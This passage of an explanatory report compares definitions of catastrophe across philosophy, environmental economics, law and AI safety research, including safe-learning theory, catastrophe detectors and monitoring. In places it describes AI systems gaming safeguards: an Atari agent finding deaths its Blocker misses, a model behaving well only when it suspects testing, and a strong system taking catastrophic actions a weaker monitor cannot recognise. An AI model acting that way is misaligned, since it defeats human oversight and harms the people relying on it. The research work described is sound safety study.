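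Potential could also mean the expected value of the future if humanity followed the best possible policy. Unlike with plain expected value, people who disagree about how wisely humanity will behave could still agree about its potential. Greaves rejects this definition because many of the scenarios that worry people involve humanity behaving badly. Assuming the best possible policy largely excludes a permanent dictatorship from the calculation. Her objection seems strongest against using the definition to estimate risk. The definition could still be used to assess humanity's potential after a dictator has taken over, which would be low even under the best policy if the regime left its subjects no effective options.

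Greaves's preferred definition also requires the loss to be permanent. She includes this condition because of a case she calls "Short-lived astronomical suffering", in which a sadist torments a vast number of victims this century. Without the condition, the sadist's act satisfies the inequality if there are enough victims.

To exclude the sadist case, the condition must refer to the value still to come at each later date. The sadist's damage is permanent in one sense, since it will always be true that the future as seen from the 2020s lost most of its value. But from 2200 onwards the future is as good as it would have been, so the loss is temporary. In the dictatorship with a 1% escape chance, the value expected after any later date is far lower than it was before the takeover, so it still qualifies as an existential catastrophe even if its subjects are lucky and escape.

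The permanence condition also affects situation B, the pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, if recovery was not certain in advance. Suppose the evidence at the time gave civilisation only a 40% chance of recovering, and failure to recover would be nearly as bad as extinction. The pandemic would then remove almost 60% of the value expected at every later date. With α at 0.5, it would be an existential catastrophe even though civilisation recovered within the century. The outcome alone therefore doesn't determine whether the definition applies.

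### Gains as large as catastrophes

If people do escape from the dictatorship in the example above, expected value rises from 5.95 to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use the term *existential eucatastrophe* for an event like this, after which expected value is much higher than before. They take the word "eucatastrophe" from J. R. R. Tolkien, who used it for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. The takeover still counts as an existential catastrophe even if people later escape.

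Cotton-Barratt and Ord also say that losing the hope of escape would be a second existential catastrophe, because most of the remaining expected value would go with it. How much is lost depends on how good life is under the regime. In the example, losing the 1% chance of escape lowers expected value from 5.95 to 5, a fall of only 16%. If the regime were worth 0.1 instead of 5, the fall would be 91%.

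Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the origin of life as their main example of a eucatastrophe that has probably happened. The evolution of multicellular life and of intelligence may be others, if they were not inevitable. Greaves adds the industrial revolution, and suggests the settlement of space and "friendly" advanced AI as future candidates. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call the chance of such an event "existential hope", by analogy with existential risk.

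The same action often both reduces risk and increases hope. Suppose that a good outcome is worth 100 and a poor one 10, and that each has a probability of 0.5, so expected value is 55. Learning that the good outcome will happen would raise expected value by 45, and learning that the poor one will happen would lower it by 45. Making the good outcome more likely therefore reduces the risk of the loss and increases the hope of the gain. If the good outcome already has a probability of 0.99, expected value is 99.1. The poor outcome would then be a catastrophe, but the good one would hardly be a eucatastrophe, because it was already expected and would add less than 1%.

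Greaves mentions another asymmetry. Founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet is an event, but never founding one is not an event that happens at any particular time. One could therefore call the founding a eucatastrophe without calling its absence a catastrophe.

### Extinction as the benchmark

Greaves measures every catastrophe against extinction, and she says outright that this picks out very bad events only if premature extinction is itself enormously bad. That premise is controversial. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sorts views on extinction into three groups. On "equivalence" views, extinction is bad only because of how it comes about, for example through billions of violent deaths. "Further-loss" views add the loss of everything that would have followed. "Pro-extinctionist" views hold that it would be better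 if humanity no longer existed.

Equivalence views fit well with person-affecting theories in ethics, on which an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone. People who never exist are not worse off, so the absence of later generations harms nobody. Greaves says only that it is less clear what such theories imply about extinction, but the simplest version would change her definition a great deal. If only people alive today count, the loss from painless extinction is the remaining lives of about eight billion people. A disease that painlessly killed 60% of them would cause roughly 60% of that loss, which passes a threshold of 0.5 even if civilisation recovered quickly. Only the permanence condition could then exclude the disease from the definition.

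The inequality misclassifies events if extinction would be an improvement. Suppose someone thinks suffering matters far more than happiness, and puts the expected value of the future at −20 and that of extinction at 0. The drop from extinction is then −20, and with α at 0.5, any event with a drop greater than −10 counts as an existential catastrophe. That includes an event that changes nothing, which has a drop of 0, and one that improves the future from −20 to −15, which has a drop of −5. Greaves anticipates that people with such views would need a different benchmark, and leaves open what it should be. If their reason is the harm humans do to other animals, she suggests counting only the value of human lives when setting the benchmark, though that would not help someone whose concern is human suffering.

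The sign of the benchmark can depend on the decision rule, even for people who value happiness and suffering equally. Greaves says that nothing depends on the formula for expected value, and that anyone who prefers another theory of decisions under uncertainty can substitute it. Pettigrew's *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?*, published in the same issue of *The Monist*, shows that a rule giving extra weight to bad outcomes can recommend hastening extinction instead of delaying it, even with the same probabilities and values. This can happen because most efforts to make a long happy future more likely also make a long miserable one more likely, though by less. Pettigrew argues that morality requires such a rule, though other philosophers disagree. Even if he is wrong about that, the choice of formula can matter a great deal to Greaves's definition.

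*Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) argues that views on which goodness has an upper limit raise a similar problem. Suppose one happy solar system is already close to the limit, but there is no limit to how bad things can get. Humanity could reach about 10²² star systems, so a future that used them all to cause suffering would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Any probability of that future above one in 10²² would make humanity's survival bad in expectation.

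Some philosophers avoid the benchmark by defining existential catastrophe without reference to value. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) defines it as any near-future event that would drastically reduce the future population of "human-originating civilization". This leaves open whether preventing such an event is good. On a theory that values only average welfare, prevention is bad if future people would be worse off than the people and other beings whose lives nobody can now affect, because adding them would lower the average. The definition seems purely descriptive, although Greaves wrote that only definitions based on extinction were. However, it misses any dictatorship that keeps its population large.

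Extinction can also be thought very bad for reasons other than lost welfare. *Unfinished Business* develops the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's idea that early extinction would be unfortunate because humanity would leave important business unfinished. Greaves's inequality could accommodate this idea, since she allows that value other than welfare may count. However, the ranking of other catastrophes might change, because a small, poor society that could still complete the business would have lost less than one would infer from its size and poverty.

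Vasco Grilo, in an April 2024 forum post on Greaves's paper, accepted her definition but argued that human extinction would usually not meet it, because another intelligent species would probably evolve. He estimated a 0.05% chance that a repeat of the mass extinction 66 million years ago would be an existential catastrophe. He in effect assumed that such a species would take 132 million years to appear on average and would have a billion years in which to do so. If the average wait were a billion years, the same formula would give 37%. We know of only one species like ours in the history of life on Earth, so the evidence can't settle which figure is closer. Grilo made an exception for extinction caused by transformative AI, which he thought more likely to be an existential catastrophe.

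Putting every outcome on one scale may be a mistake. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats existential catastrophe as several separate endpoints (biological extinction, the collapse of civilisation and the loss of human agency), each with its own probability. People who disagree about how bad extinction is could agree on all three probabilities. But to choose which probability to reduce, they would still need to compare how bad the endpoints are.

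### Losses below the threshold

A lasting loss of 5% is far below any α that Greaves suggests, but MacAskill and Assadi argue that such losses can matter more than existential risk. In their example, "Strong World Government", terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of human extinction this century. A world government would remove the risk, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and reduce the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times. If a future with neither extinction nor the world government is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government, compared with a certain 95 with it. Bostrom's maxipok rule is to minimise the chance of existential catastrophe, so following it would mean choosing the world government despite its lower expected value.

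The example counts against using the category of existential catastrophe to decide what deserves attention, but not against Greaves's inequality as a definition. Greaves never says that people should ignore smaller losses, and anyone who calculates expected value will see that 99 is more than 95. MacAskill and Assadi propose a wider category of "grand challenges", events around which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Their threshold is one five-hundredth of the lower of Greaves's two values for α.

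How much this matters depends on whether possible futures fall into two groups, one very good and the other nearly worthless. Bostrom has said the concept of existential risk is most useful if they do. MacAskill and Assadi think they probably don't. A permanent dictator could want almost anything, so the resulting society could be anywhere between terrible and excellent. Different groups might also divide up the stars, and some would use their share well and others badly.

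A commenter on a forum version of MacAskill and Assadi's *Against Maxipok* defended a weaker form of Bostrom's view. The commenter argued that most arrangements that could become permanent and lead away from the best futures would leave a world less than 10% as good as it could have been. These would count as existential catastrophes whether the threshold α were 0.5 or 0.9, so the choice between them would matter little. But if the possible losses are spread evenly between nothing and everything, as the paper's examples suggest they could be, many will fall between those two thresholds.

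## Catastrophe as a mistake that cannot be repaired

Greaves counts a loss of value as an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent. Some machine-learning researchers leave out the calculation of value and call any harm that nobody can repair a catastrophe. This rule is easier to build into a mathematical model, but its scope depends on what "repair" means. Economists and lawyers had already spent decades on that question, mostly when dealing with forests, endangered species and the climate.

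### Irreversibility in economics and law

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered a redwood forest that could stay a wilderness or be opened to clear-cut logging. Nobody yet knows how much either use will be worth, and logging is effectively irreversible. They argued that anyone deciding whether to log should reduce the expected benefits of logging to account for the options it removes.

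Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. Developing the land in the first period locks in development for the second. At the start of the second period, people learn what developed land (D) and preserved land (P) are worth. Someone who waited can then pick the better use, while someone who fixes the choice in advance can only pick the use that looks better on average. The difference is the *option value*, where E means the expected value:

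option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

Option value is never negative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developed land will be worth 60 in the second period and preserved land either 100 or 10, with equal probability. Developing now also earns 10 in the first period, while preserving earns nothing. Preserved land is worth 55 on average, so a planner who ignores the chance to learn will develop at once, for a total of 70. A planner who waits to learn the value of preserved land will preserve it if it is worth 100 and develop it otherwise, for an expected total of 80. The option value is this 80 minus the 60 that developed land is worth in the second period. That makes it 20, which is more than the 10 lost by waiting.

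As an OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis points out, option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. It therefore can't measure how bad an irreversible loss is. If everyone already knows that an act would be disastrous, no later information could change the decision, and the option value of refraining from it is zero.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein brought option value into the law of risk. His *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposes two separate principles. When regulators don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. When the worst case would be catastrophic, they should take special precautions against it. Separate principles make sense only if some irreversible harms are not catastrophic.

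Every event is irreversible in the literal sense, so irreversibility alone can't separate catastrophes from other events. Sunstein (2008) notes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that time runs in one direction, so a person who plays tennis instead of working has lost that afternoon forever. Whether an act is reversible also depends on how one describes it. A government can remove a highway, but it can't undo having built one on that land in May.

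Environmentalists use "irreversible" in a narrower sense, and Sunstein finds two ideas behind it. One is option value, the value of keeping choices open. The other is that some losses, such as the extinction of a tiger species, are unique, so money or other goods can't make up for them.

Sunstein also doubts that there is a clear line between reversible and irreversible harm. Many damaged places can be restored, so what matters is how much restoration would cost and how long it would take. Even a permanent loss may not matter much. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, but it doesn't call for a special principle to prevent it. Sunstein suggests that irreversibility is "a kind of amplifier", which makes a serious harm worse but can't make a trivial one serious. By contrast, the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment refers to "serious or irreversible damage", which would include trivial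 changes as long as they were permanent.

A definition that uses irreversibility to identify catastrophes must specify what was lost and in how much detail to describe it. It must also set a limit on cost, time or probability beyond which a repair counts as impossible, and a minimum size for the harm. Describing the loss and limiting what counts as a possible repair make "irreversible" precise. But irreversibility doesn't determine how large the harm must be, so the threshold problem remains.

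### Traps

Computer scientists define irreversibility precisely using a *Markov decision process*, a simple model of an agent acting in a world. The model has a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of moving from one state to another after each action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A *trap* is a set of states that the agent cannot leave under any policy, because every action available there keeps the agent in the trap with probability 1.

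*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can find out which is which only by trying one, after which it cannot switch. Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees work by trying everything, so they need an assumption that rules such problems out, usually that every state can be reached again or that someone periodically resets the agent to the start.

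Heaven is as much a trap as Hell, so a definition that counted every trap as a catastrophe would include the permanent achievement of a good future. A rule against entering traps would also not help an agent whose only two actions both lead into one. Sunstein similarly argues that regulators often have to choose between irreversible harms. For example, cutting fossil fuel use may increase reliance on nuclear power, which has irreversible risks of its own.

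The definition of a trap has the same problem as the lost afternoon. If the description of a state includes the date, no policy can return to yesterday's state, so the whole future is a trap. To avoid this, the modeller has to treat some different states as the same, for example by recording that a city has working hospitals but not which bricks are in their walls. The choice of which states to treat as the same largely determines which losses count as permanent.

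Situation C, the AI-backed dictatorship, is not a trap by the strict definition, because it has a 1% chance of ending. One could relax the definition to cover any set of states that even the best policy has at most a 1% chance of leaving. Whether C qualifies would then depend on whose policies are considered. The dictator could perhaps restore free government by resigning, while the subjects may have no way to restore it. Irreversibility therefore expresses what is wrong with C only if the policies considered are those available to the people who would want to go back.

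### Measuring what can still be reached

A trap is all or nothing, but an action can also remove only some future options. Two early proposals from AI safety research quantified this partial loss. They were meant to penalise an agent for unnecessary side effects rather than to define catastrophe, but both show what happens when someone tries to measure lost options.

In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability*, which compares the current state with a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. In its simplest form, the penalty is the share of all states that are reachable from the baseline but not from the current state. For example, a room with a vase that is intact or broken and a door that is open or closed has four possible states. All four are reachable while the vase is intact. Closing the door has a penalty of zero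 because the agent can open it again. Breaking the vase makes two of the four states unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5.

This separates the reversible act from the irreversible one, but the size of the penalty depends on how the modeller divides up the world. Suppose instead that the vase can stand in any of 100 places or be broken, and that a person in the room is either alive or dead, which gives 202 states. Breaking the vase puts 200 of them out of reach, a penalty of 99%, while killing the person puts 101 out of reach, a penalty of 50%. The modeller could correct this by giving more weight to states where the person is alive, but choosing the weights means deciding what matters, which counting states had seemed to avoid.

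Relative reachability also penalizes only lost options. In situation E, AI agents break into another company's computers, which may give them more options than before, so they might face no penalty. *Attainable utility preservation*, published by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2020, can detect such gains. The designer chooses a set of auxiliary goals, which can be arbitrary, and the method penalizes the agent for any increase or decrease in its ability to achieve each of them, compared with doing nothing.

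Suppose a robot has two auxiliary goals, fetching a box from a locked storeroom and reaching the far corner of the room. If it does nothing, it could achieve them with scores of 0.5 and 0.8. Picking up a master key raises the first score to 1, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking the vase changes neither score, so it has no penalty. The penalty for the key is a false positive if the robot will only ever use it to fetch boxes. The lack of a penalty for the vase is a false negative. A person's death could go unpenalised in the same way, because the penalty measures changes in what the agent can do, not what happens to anyone else.

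Comparing the world with what would have happened anyway leads to another false negative. If a pandemic is already spreading and the agent could stop it but does nothing, the world stays at the baseline, so neither measure gives a penalty. This may be acceptable in a rule about an agent's side effects, but it would be strange for a definition of catastrophe to leave out such a pandemic.

Later researchers have tried to have agents learn which changes are reversible instead of assuming that the designer knows. A 2021 method by Grinsztajn and colleagues uses the order in which states appear. If one state always comes before another, the agent infers that it can't get back from the second to the first. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that this method has no formal guarantee of good performance. Their own approach works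 directly with the probability of catastrophe instead of with reachability.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell use "catastrophe" for any kind of irreparable harm. They include serious medical errors, a crashed robotic vehicle and discriminatory prison sentences, as well as the larger disasters that other definitions cover.

In this model, an agent acts for T rounds. In each round it observes an input, such as a patient's scan, and then either chooses an action or asks a *mentor*, who shows what they would do. The payoff for a round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds.

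Most learning theory uses the sum or average of payoffs instead, which can hide a large difference in risk. An agent with a 99.9% chance of safety in each round has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. At 99.99% per round, its chance of surviving is 90%, although the average chance of safety per round has risen by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

| Chance of safety per round | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds | 10,000 rounds |
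|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.999% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A system that acts a million times would need a risk of about one in ten million per action to have a 90% chance of never causing a catastrophe. The overall risk depends as much on the number of actions as on the risk of each one, so it can't be calculated if a company reports only the rate per action.

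The condition "given that none has happened yet" is essential. Suppose that one system in a thousand has a fault that causes a catastrophe in its first round, and the others have no fault at all. A system picked at random has a 99.9% chance of surviving the first round. If it does, it is certain to survive the rest, so its chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is still 99.9%. Multiplying 99.9% by itself 1,000 times would give 37%, but that is correct only if every round carries a 0.1% risk for systems that have survived so far. The model allows the risk to vary from round to round and doesn't require the rounds to be independent.

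The standard goal in this branch of learning theory is for the average shortfall per round to approach zero as the number of rounds grows. That goal is too weak here. If the risk per round were 1 divided by the square root of T, it would be 1% for 10,000 rounds and 0.1% for a million. The average risk falls towards zero, but the chance of surviving all the rounds falls towards zero as well. Plaut and colleagues require the total to approach zero. They define the agent's *regret* as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's:

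regret = (product of the mentor's payoffs) − (product of the agent's payoffs)

The goal is for the regret to approach zero as T grows and for the agent to become self-sufficient, meaning that the share of rounds in which it asks for help also approaches zero.

### Why an agent needs help, and when help is enough

The first result in the 2024 paper is that, in general, an agent's worst-case regret approaches 1 if it asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds. In the worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor is certain to avoid one.

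The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which action is safe in one section doesn't help identify the safe action in another. There are far more sections than questions the agent can ask, so it has to guess in most of them. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, the agent chooses wrongly in about 45% of the rounds. If the risk from a wrong action averages one in 40,000 and never exceeds one in 20,000, the agent's chance of surviving every round is roughly one in 77,000. A detector that labels single actions might flag none of them, because no action in the example is very dangerous.

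The positive result needs extra assumptions. One is *local generalisation*, which means that an action that was right in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Formally, reusing the mentor's answer from one input on another reduces safety by at most a constant, L, times the distance between the two inputs. In the 2025 paper's example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, describing the spots by size alone would break the assumption, and a better description would have to place them far apart.

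Plaut and colleagues also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where no mistake is catastrophic. They use two standard measures of a class's complexity, the Littlestone and VC dimensions, which reflect how many arbitrary patterns of answers its policies can reproduce. Under the weaker VC condition, they also assume that the inputs are not too concentrated on a few points. The negative result doesn't apply to such classes because its proof needs policies that can follow any pattern across an ever larger number of sections.

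Under these assumptions, there is an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking for help both approach zero. It keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers, which limits how often the agent is wrong. It usually follows a policy chosen according to the weights, but occasionally asks for help at random. It also asks whenever the current input is far from every earlier input for which the mentor recommended the action it is about to take, which limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

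This guarantee is relative to the mentor. If the mentor is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the long run, an agent that does the same has almost no regret. The paper acknowledges this and suggests that if no mentor is nearly always safe, it may be better not to use AI for the task.

The algorithm also contains no definition of catastrophe. The agent never observes its payoffs, because people see whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's choices, and the guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. A hospital could therefore use such an agent without deciding how many deaths make a catastrophe, but the doctor acting as mentor would have to recognise dangerous actions. If the mentor doesn't regard some slow harm as a danger, the method will not lead the agent to avoid it.

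### When actions change the world

The 2024 model evaluates the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of inputs, so it does not capture how irreversible mistakes change later situations. The 2025 paper extends the result to decision processes with traps, where the agent must earn reward as well as avoid disaster, without being reset to the start.

The extension required a suitable definition of regret. Some earlier work compared the agent with a good policy placed in the same states. By that measure, an agent in Hell performs perfectly, because every action available there is equally bad. Plaut and colleagues instead start the mentor and the agent in the same state, let each follow its own course, and compare their total rewards. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent loses almost all the reward it could have earned. Greaves makes a similar comparison when she measures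 a permanent dictatorship against the expectations people had before it began.

The proof has three steps. The first takes an algorithm that receives the right answer in every round and adapts it to receive answers only when it requests them. The second adds requests for help in unfamiliar states, which gives the guarantee against catastrophe. The third shows that an algorithm with this guarantee in every environment that meets the assumptions will also earn nearly as much reward as the mentor. The shortfall in reward is at most T + 1 times the regret about catastrophe, here measured by adding up the payoffs. The factor of T appears because one wrong action can affect the reward in every later round. If the regret about catastrophe shrinks to zero, the shortfall per round also shrinks to zero.

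Theorem 10, the main result, shows that such an agent exists even when there are infinitely many states and some can never be reached again. Plaut and colleagues believe it is the first result of its kind. The theorem is consistent with the Heaven or Hell problem because the agent can ask the mentor which way to go.

The guarantee weakens as situations become more complicated. If describing a state takes n numbers, the bound on requests for help over T rounds grows roughly as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constants, over a million rounds the bound allows an agent to ask for help in about 3% of rounds if n is 1, 53% if n is 10, and 93% if n is 100. Describing a real hospital ward or computer network would take far more than 100 numbers. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with existing data could greatly reduce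 the number of requests.

The agent also has to judge perfectly how similar two states are, which means always knowing when it is in an unfamiliar situation, a major unsolved problem in machine learning. It cannot learn from near misses, as a person might learn to take more care with food after a bad case of food poisoning. The theorem is best read as showing that an agent can, in principle, learn safely in a world with traps if it has a mentor and strong assumptions hold.

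### Irreversibility as a test of catastrophe

Plaut and colleagues count a car crash as a catastrophe because the car "cannot compensate for a crash by driving superbly later". Whether later success can make up for a harm is a different question from whether the world can return to its earlier state. If the crash injures someone, replacing the car with an identical one restores most of the earlier state but doesn't make up for the injury. Conversely, a factory that destroys a unique machine can never get it back, but might earn enough from a new one to make up for the loss.

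On either reading, irreversibility is too broad a criterion to single out catastrophes on the scale that Bostrom discusses or SB 53 covers. If a robot breaks an heirloom vase, the loss is permanent, however well the robot behaves afterward. This breadth is useful to a learning theorist, because a proof that covers every irreparable harm also covers the largest ones. But a law that required a report of every irreparable harm would overwhelm its regulator with reports of minor losses.

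Irreversibility can also be too strong a requirement. Greaves's case of short-lived astronomical suffering shows that a harm of almost any size fails the test if it ends and leaves no lasting damage. Situation B, the pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, is less extreme. Civilisation recovers within a century, so the pandemic is reversible if only population, industry and institutions count. If individual people also count, it is irreversible, since the 800 million dead do not come back. But by that standard, the 60 deaths in situation A are irreversible too, as is any single death.

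Sunstein's amplifier handles these cases better because it starts with the size of the harm. The pandemic still counts as an enormous harm even though it ends, and the permanent loss of the vase still counts as trivial. But the amplifier needs a limit. If one simply multiplied the harm per year by the number of years, a permanent harm of 1 unit a year would, after a million years, outweigh a disaster that did a million units of harm in one year.

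Whether the harm in Situation E can be repaired depends on what the agents did inside the other company's systems. The company can shut them out and rebuild its computers, but nobody can make copied files secret again. Little was lost in the situation as given, so any irreversible harm is small.

Situation D is irreversible because people can no longer take back the decisions they handed to AI systems. If those people would have prospered less without the systems, comparing rewards as the 2025 paper does could show no loss, unless the reward included the ability to change course. The strict trap test would count D as a catastrophe, but it would also count Heaven as one.

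## Catastrophe as a label on what a system does or aims at

An agent that copies a safe mentor can avoid catastrophes without a definition of them, but some machine-learning researchers define catastrophe with a *predicate*, a rule that returns true or false. Some apply the rule to what a system does, and others to what it aims at. A *catastrophe detector* is a person or program that applies such a rule to a system's behaviour. These rules rarely include a number of deaths or a share of lost value, so whoever labels the examples decides what counts as a catastrophe.

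### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

Paul Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes*, a post from 2016 that he republished in 2019, defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian.

In Christiano's model, an agent works through a series of episodes. Each episode produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of what the agent observed and did. During training, an *oracle* (for instance, a quality-assurance analyst) can judge whether any transcript, including an invented one, is catastrophic. In real use there is no time to ask the oracle, and the agent fails if it produces even one catastrophic transcript. Christiano measures an agent by its probability of failing and by the reward it earns if it doesn't fail, so a high reward can't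 make up for a catastrophe.

The oracle should mark a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible, meaning that people had a right to expect the agent to handle them. For example, the oracle would not mark a car crash as catastrophic if the car had received camera images that no real road could produce.

Judging decisions can give different answers from judging outcomes. If a medical system recommends the right drug and the patient dies of a reaction nobody could have predicted, the outcome is terrible but the decision was sound. A system that recommends a lethal dose has made a catastrophically bad decision, even if nobody is hurt because the pharmacy is out of stock. Christiano's label therefore depends more on what could be expected when the decision was made than on what happened afterwards.

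The model also assumes that some policies never produce a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out in a comment on Christiano's post that this can't be true if the oracle judges only outcomes and the environment can do anything a computer program could do. Some environment would then produce an observation the oracle condemns whatever the agent does, so no policy would be safe. The assumption can hold only if the environment is limited or the oracle can judge actions. Shah suspected that judging actions would mean asking whether the agent was knowingly causing something bad. He also doubted that researchers need to train against catastrophes explicitly, since even a fairly weak agent that accepted human correction would know enough to avoid them, but he supported the work because stronger guarantees would be better.

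A label on decisions can cover situation E, the break-in by AI agents, because an oracle can label a decision catastrophic even if it does little harm. Whether the label covers situation A, the attack that kills 60 people, depends on what the AI system could tell about the attackers' plans. If they split their questions into innocent-looking pieces, the system may not have made a bad decision. In situation D, people hand over their decisions across thirty years and millions of transcripts. Each transcript may be harmless, so an oracle that read them one at a time might never label any decision catastrophic.

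### Catastrophes too rare to find by testing

A human oracle may not recognise a catastrophic action by a system that is more capable than any human. Christiano's answer is a team of people and AI systems that is together more competent than the system it judges. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* examines what such a judge would have to do, using an imaginary AI engineering assistant. The assistant, M, receives a project description, x, and suggests an action, M(x). A catastrophe detector, C, then says whether the action would cause large-scale harm, such as by creating a doomsday device. The quantity of interest is:

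P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from a distribution D of project descriptions

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls a behaviour catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world. This sounds like Christiano's definition, but ARC counts a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian as undesirable rather than catastrophic, and gives destroying all life on Earth as an example of a catastrophe. People who use this criterion can evidently disagree about which events meet it.

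The scenario assumes that C has a reasonable chance of catching every kind of catastrophe, and that an assistant can be useful without ever triggering it. The developers can use C during training, but running it on every later suggestion would cost too much. Nobody yet knows how to build such a detector. The default plan is to have a weaker, trusted AI system examine each action, with more time to think than M had. It could question M, run experiments and flag anything it didn't understand. Even a small chance of recognising each catastrophic action would be useful. But if M could identify catastrophic actions that the weaker system had no chance of recognising, M could take them while appearing harmless.

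Even if C works perfectly, testing can fail to show that M is safe, because billions of samples may not contain a single catastrophe. If *n* independent tests find no failures, the usual 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. A billion tests without a failure are therefore compatible with a rate of three in a billion, which would mean about 300 catastrophes in 100 billion uses. This calculation assumes that real use resembles the tests, but a system with harmful aims might behave well whenever it suspected it was being tested.

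The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate the probability from the internal structure of the network instead. In its example, C flags an action only if 20 measurements are all too large at once. If a separate feature inside M causes each of them, and each feature is active 1% of the time, the estimated probability is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure with any feasible number of tests. The estimate depends heavily on the features being independent, since if they always occurred together the true probability would be 1%. When the centre published the proposal, its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling, a standard technique that tests unusual inputs more often and corrects for this.

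### Stipulated catastrophes in Atari games

An early experiment used a person as the detector. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, wanted an agent to learn by trial and error without ever making a catastrophic error. They defined catastrophic actions as those that the human overseer considers unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. Nothing in an Atari game is really a catastrophe, so they stipulated one for each of three games:

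- In Pong, the agent's paddle moves close to the bottom of the screen.
- In Space Invaders, the agent shoots its own defensive barriers.
- In Road Runner, the agent loses a life on the first level.

One of the researchers watched each agent for about four and a half hours, blocking catastrophic actions and substituting safe ones. A program called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and took over. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused none, and the death rate in Road Runner fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001.

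The first Blocker for Road Runner did much worse. An agent can score more points by dying at the right moment and replaying the easy first level, and after 16 million frames the agent found a way of dying that the Blocker didn't recognise. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames. The retrained Blocker worked fairly well, cutting the average death rate by a factor of 20, so a few mislabelled examples had apparently caused much of the first Blocker's failure.

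They also tried letting catastrophes happen and penalising the agents for them, but the agents never entirely stopped causing them. In Pong, the cause was "catastrophic forgetting", the tendency of a neural network to lose what it learned earlier as it learns new things. The agent had to repeat the catastrophe occasionally to relearn to avoid it.

All three stipulated catastrophes were *locally avoidable*, meaning that a change of course just before the event would prevent it. In Pong, the overseer only had to notice that the paddle was about to enter the forbidden zone and move it up. Losing a point is often not locally avoidable, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier. To block that mistake, the overseer would have to understand the game well enough to see where it would lead. Many of the catastrophes in this report are also not locally avoidable. For example,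 if people lose control of AI systems over thirty years, the last decision they hand over may be no worse than the first.

Labelling takes a lot of time, even for simple catastrophes. Saunders and colleagues calculated the total time as the time per label, times the number of observations for each catastrophic one, times the number of catastrophic examples needed to train a detector. In Pong that was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. Labelling takes longer when the agent is already safer, because catastrophic observations are rarer. Once an agent has learned to avoid the forbidden zone, only about one observation in 100,000 is catastrophic, and collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days.

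### Injuries in fan fiction

Five years later, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research aimed for much higher reliability with a catastrophe that is harder to define. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) gave a language model three sentences of a fan-fiction story and had it write a fourth, which was not supposed to introduce an injury. A second model, the classifier, scored each proposed sentence, and the system rejected any that scored above a threshold. A catastrophic failure was a sentence that introduced an injury and that the classifier let through.

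For the labellers, an injury counted if it was at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, happened to a living person or animal, and had begun by the end of the new sentence. Illness and death also counted, as did a sentence revealing that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed. The labellers had to go by the most natural reading of the text, and a separate document covered borderline cases. In training, the team treated every "unsure" label as an injury.

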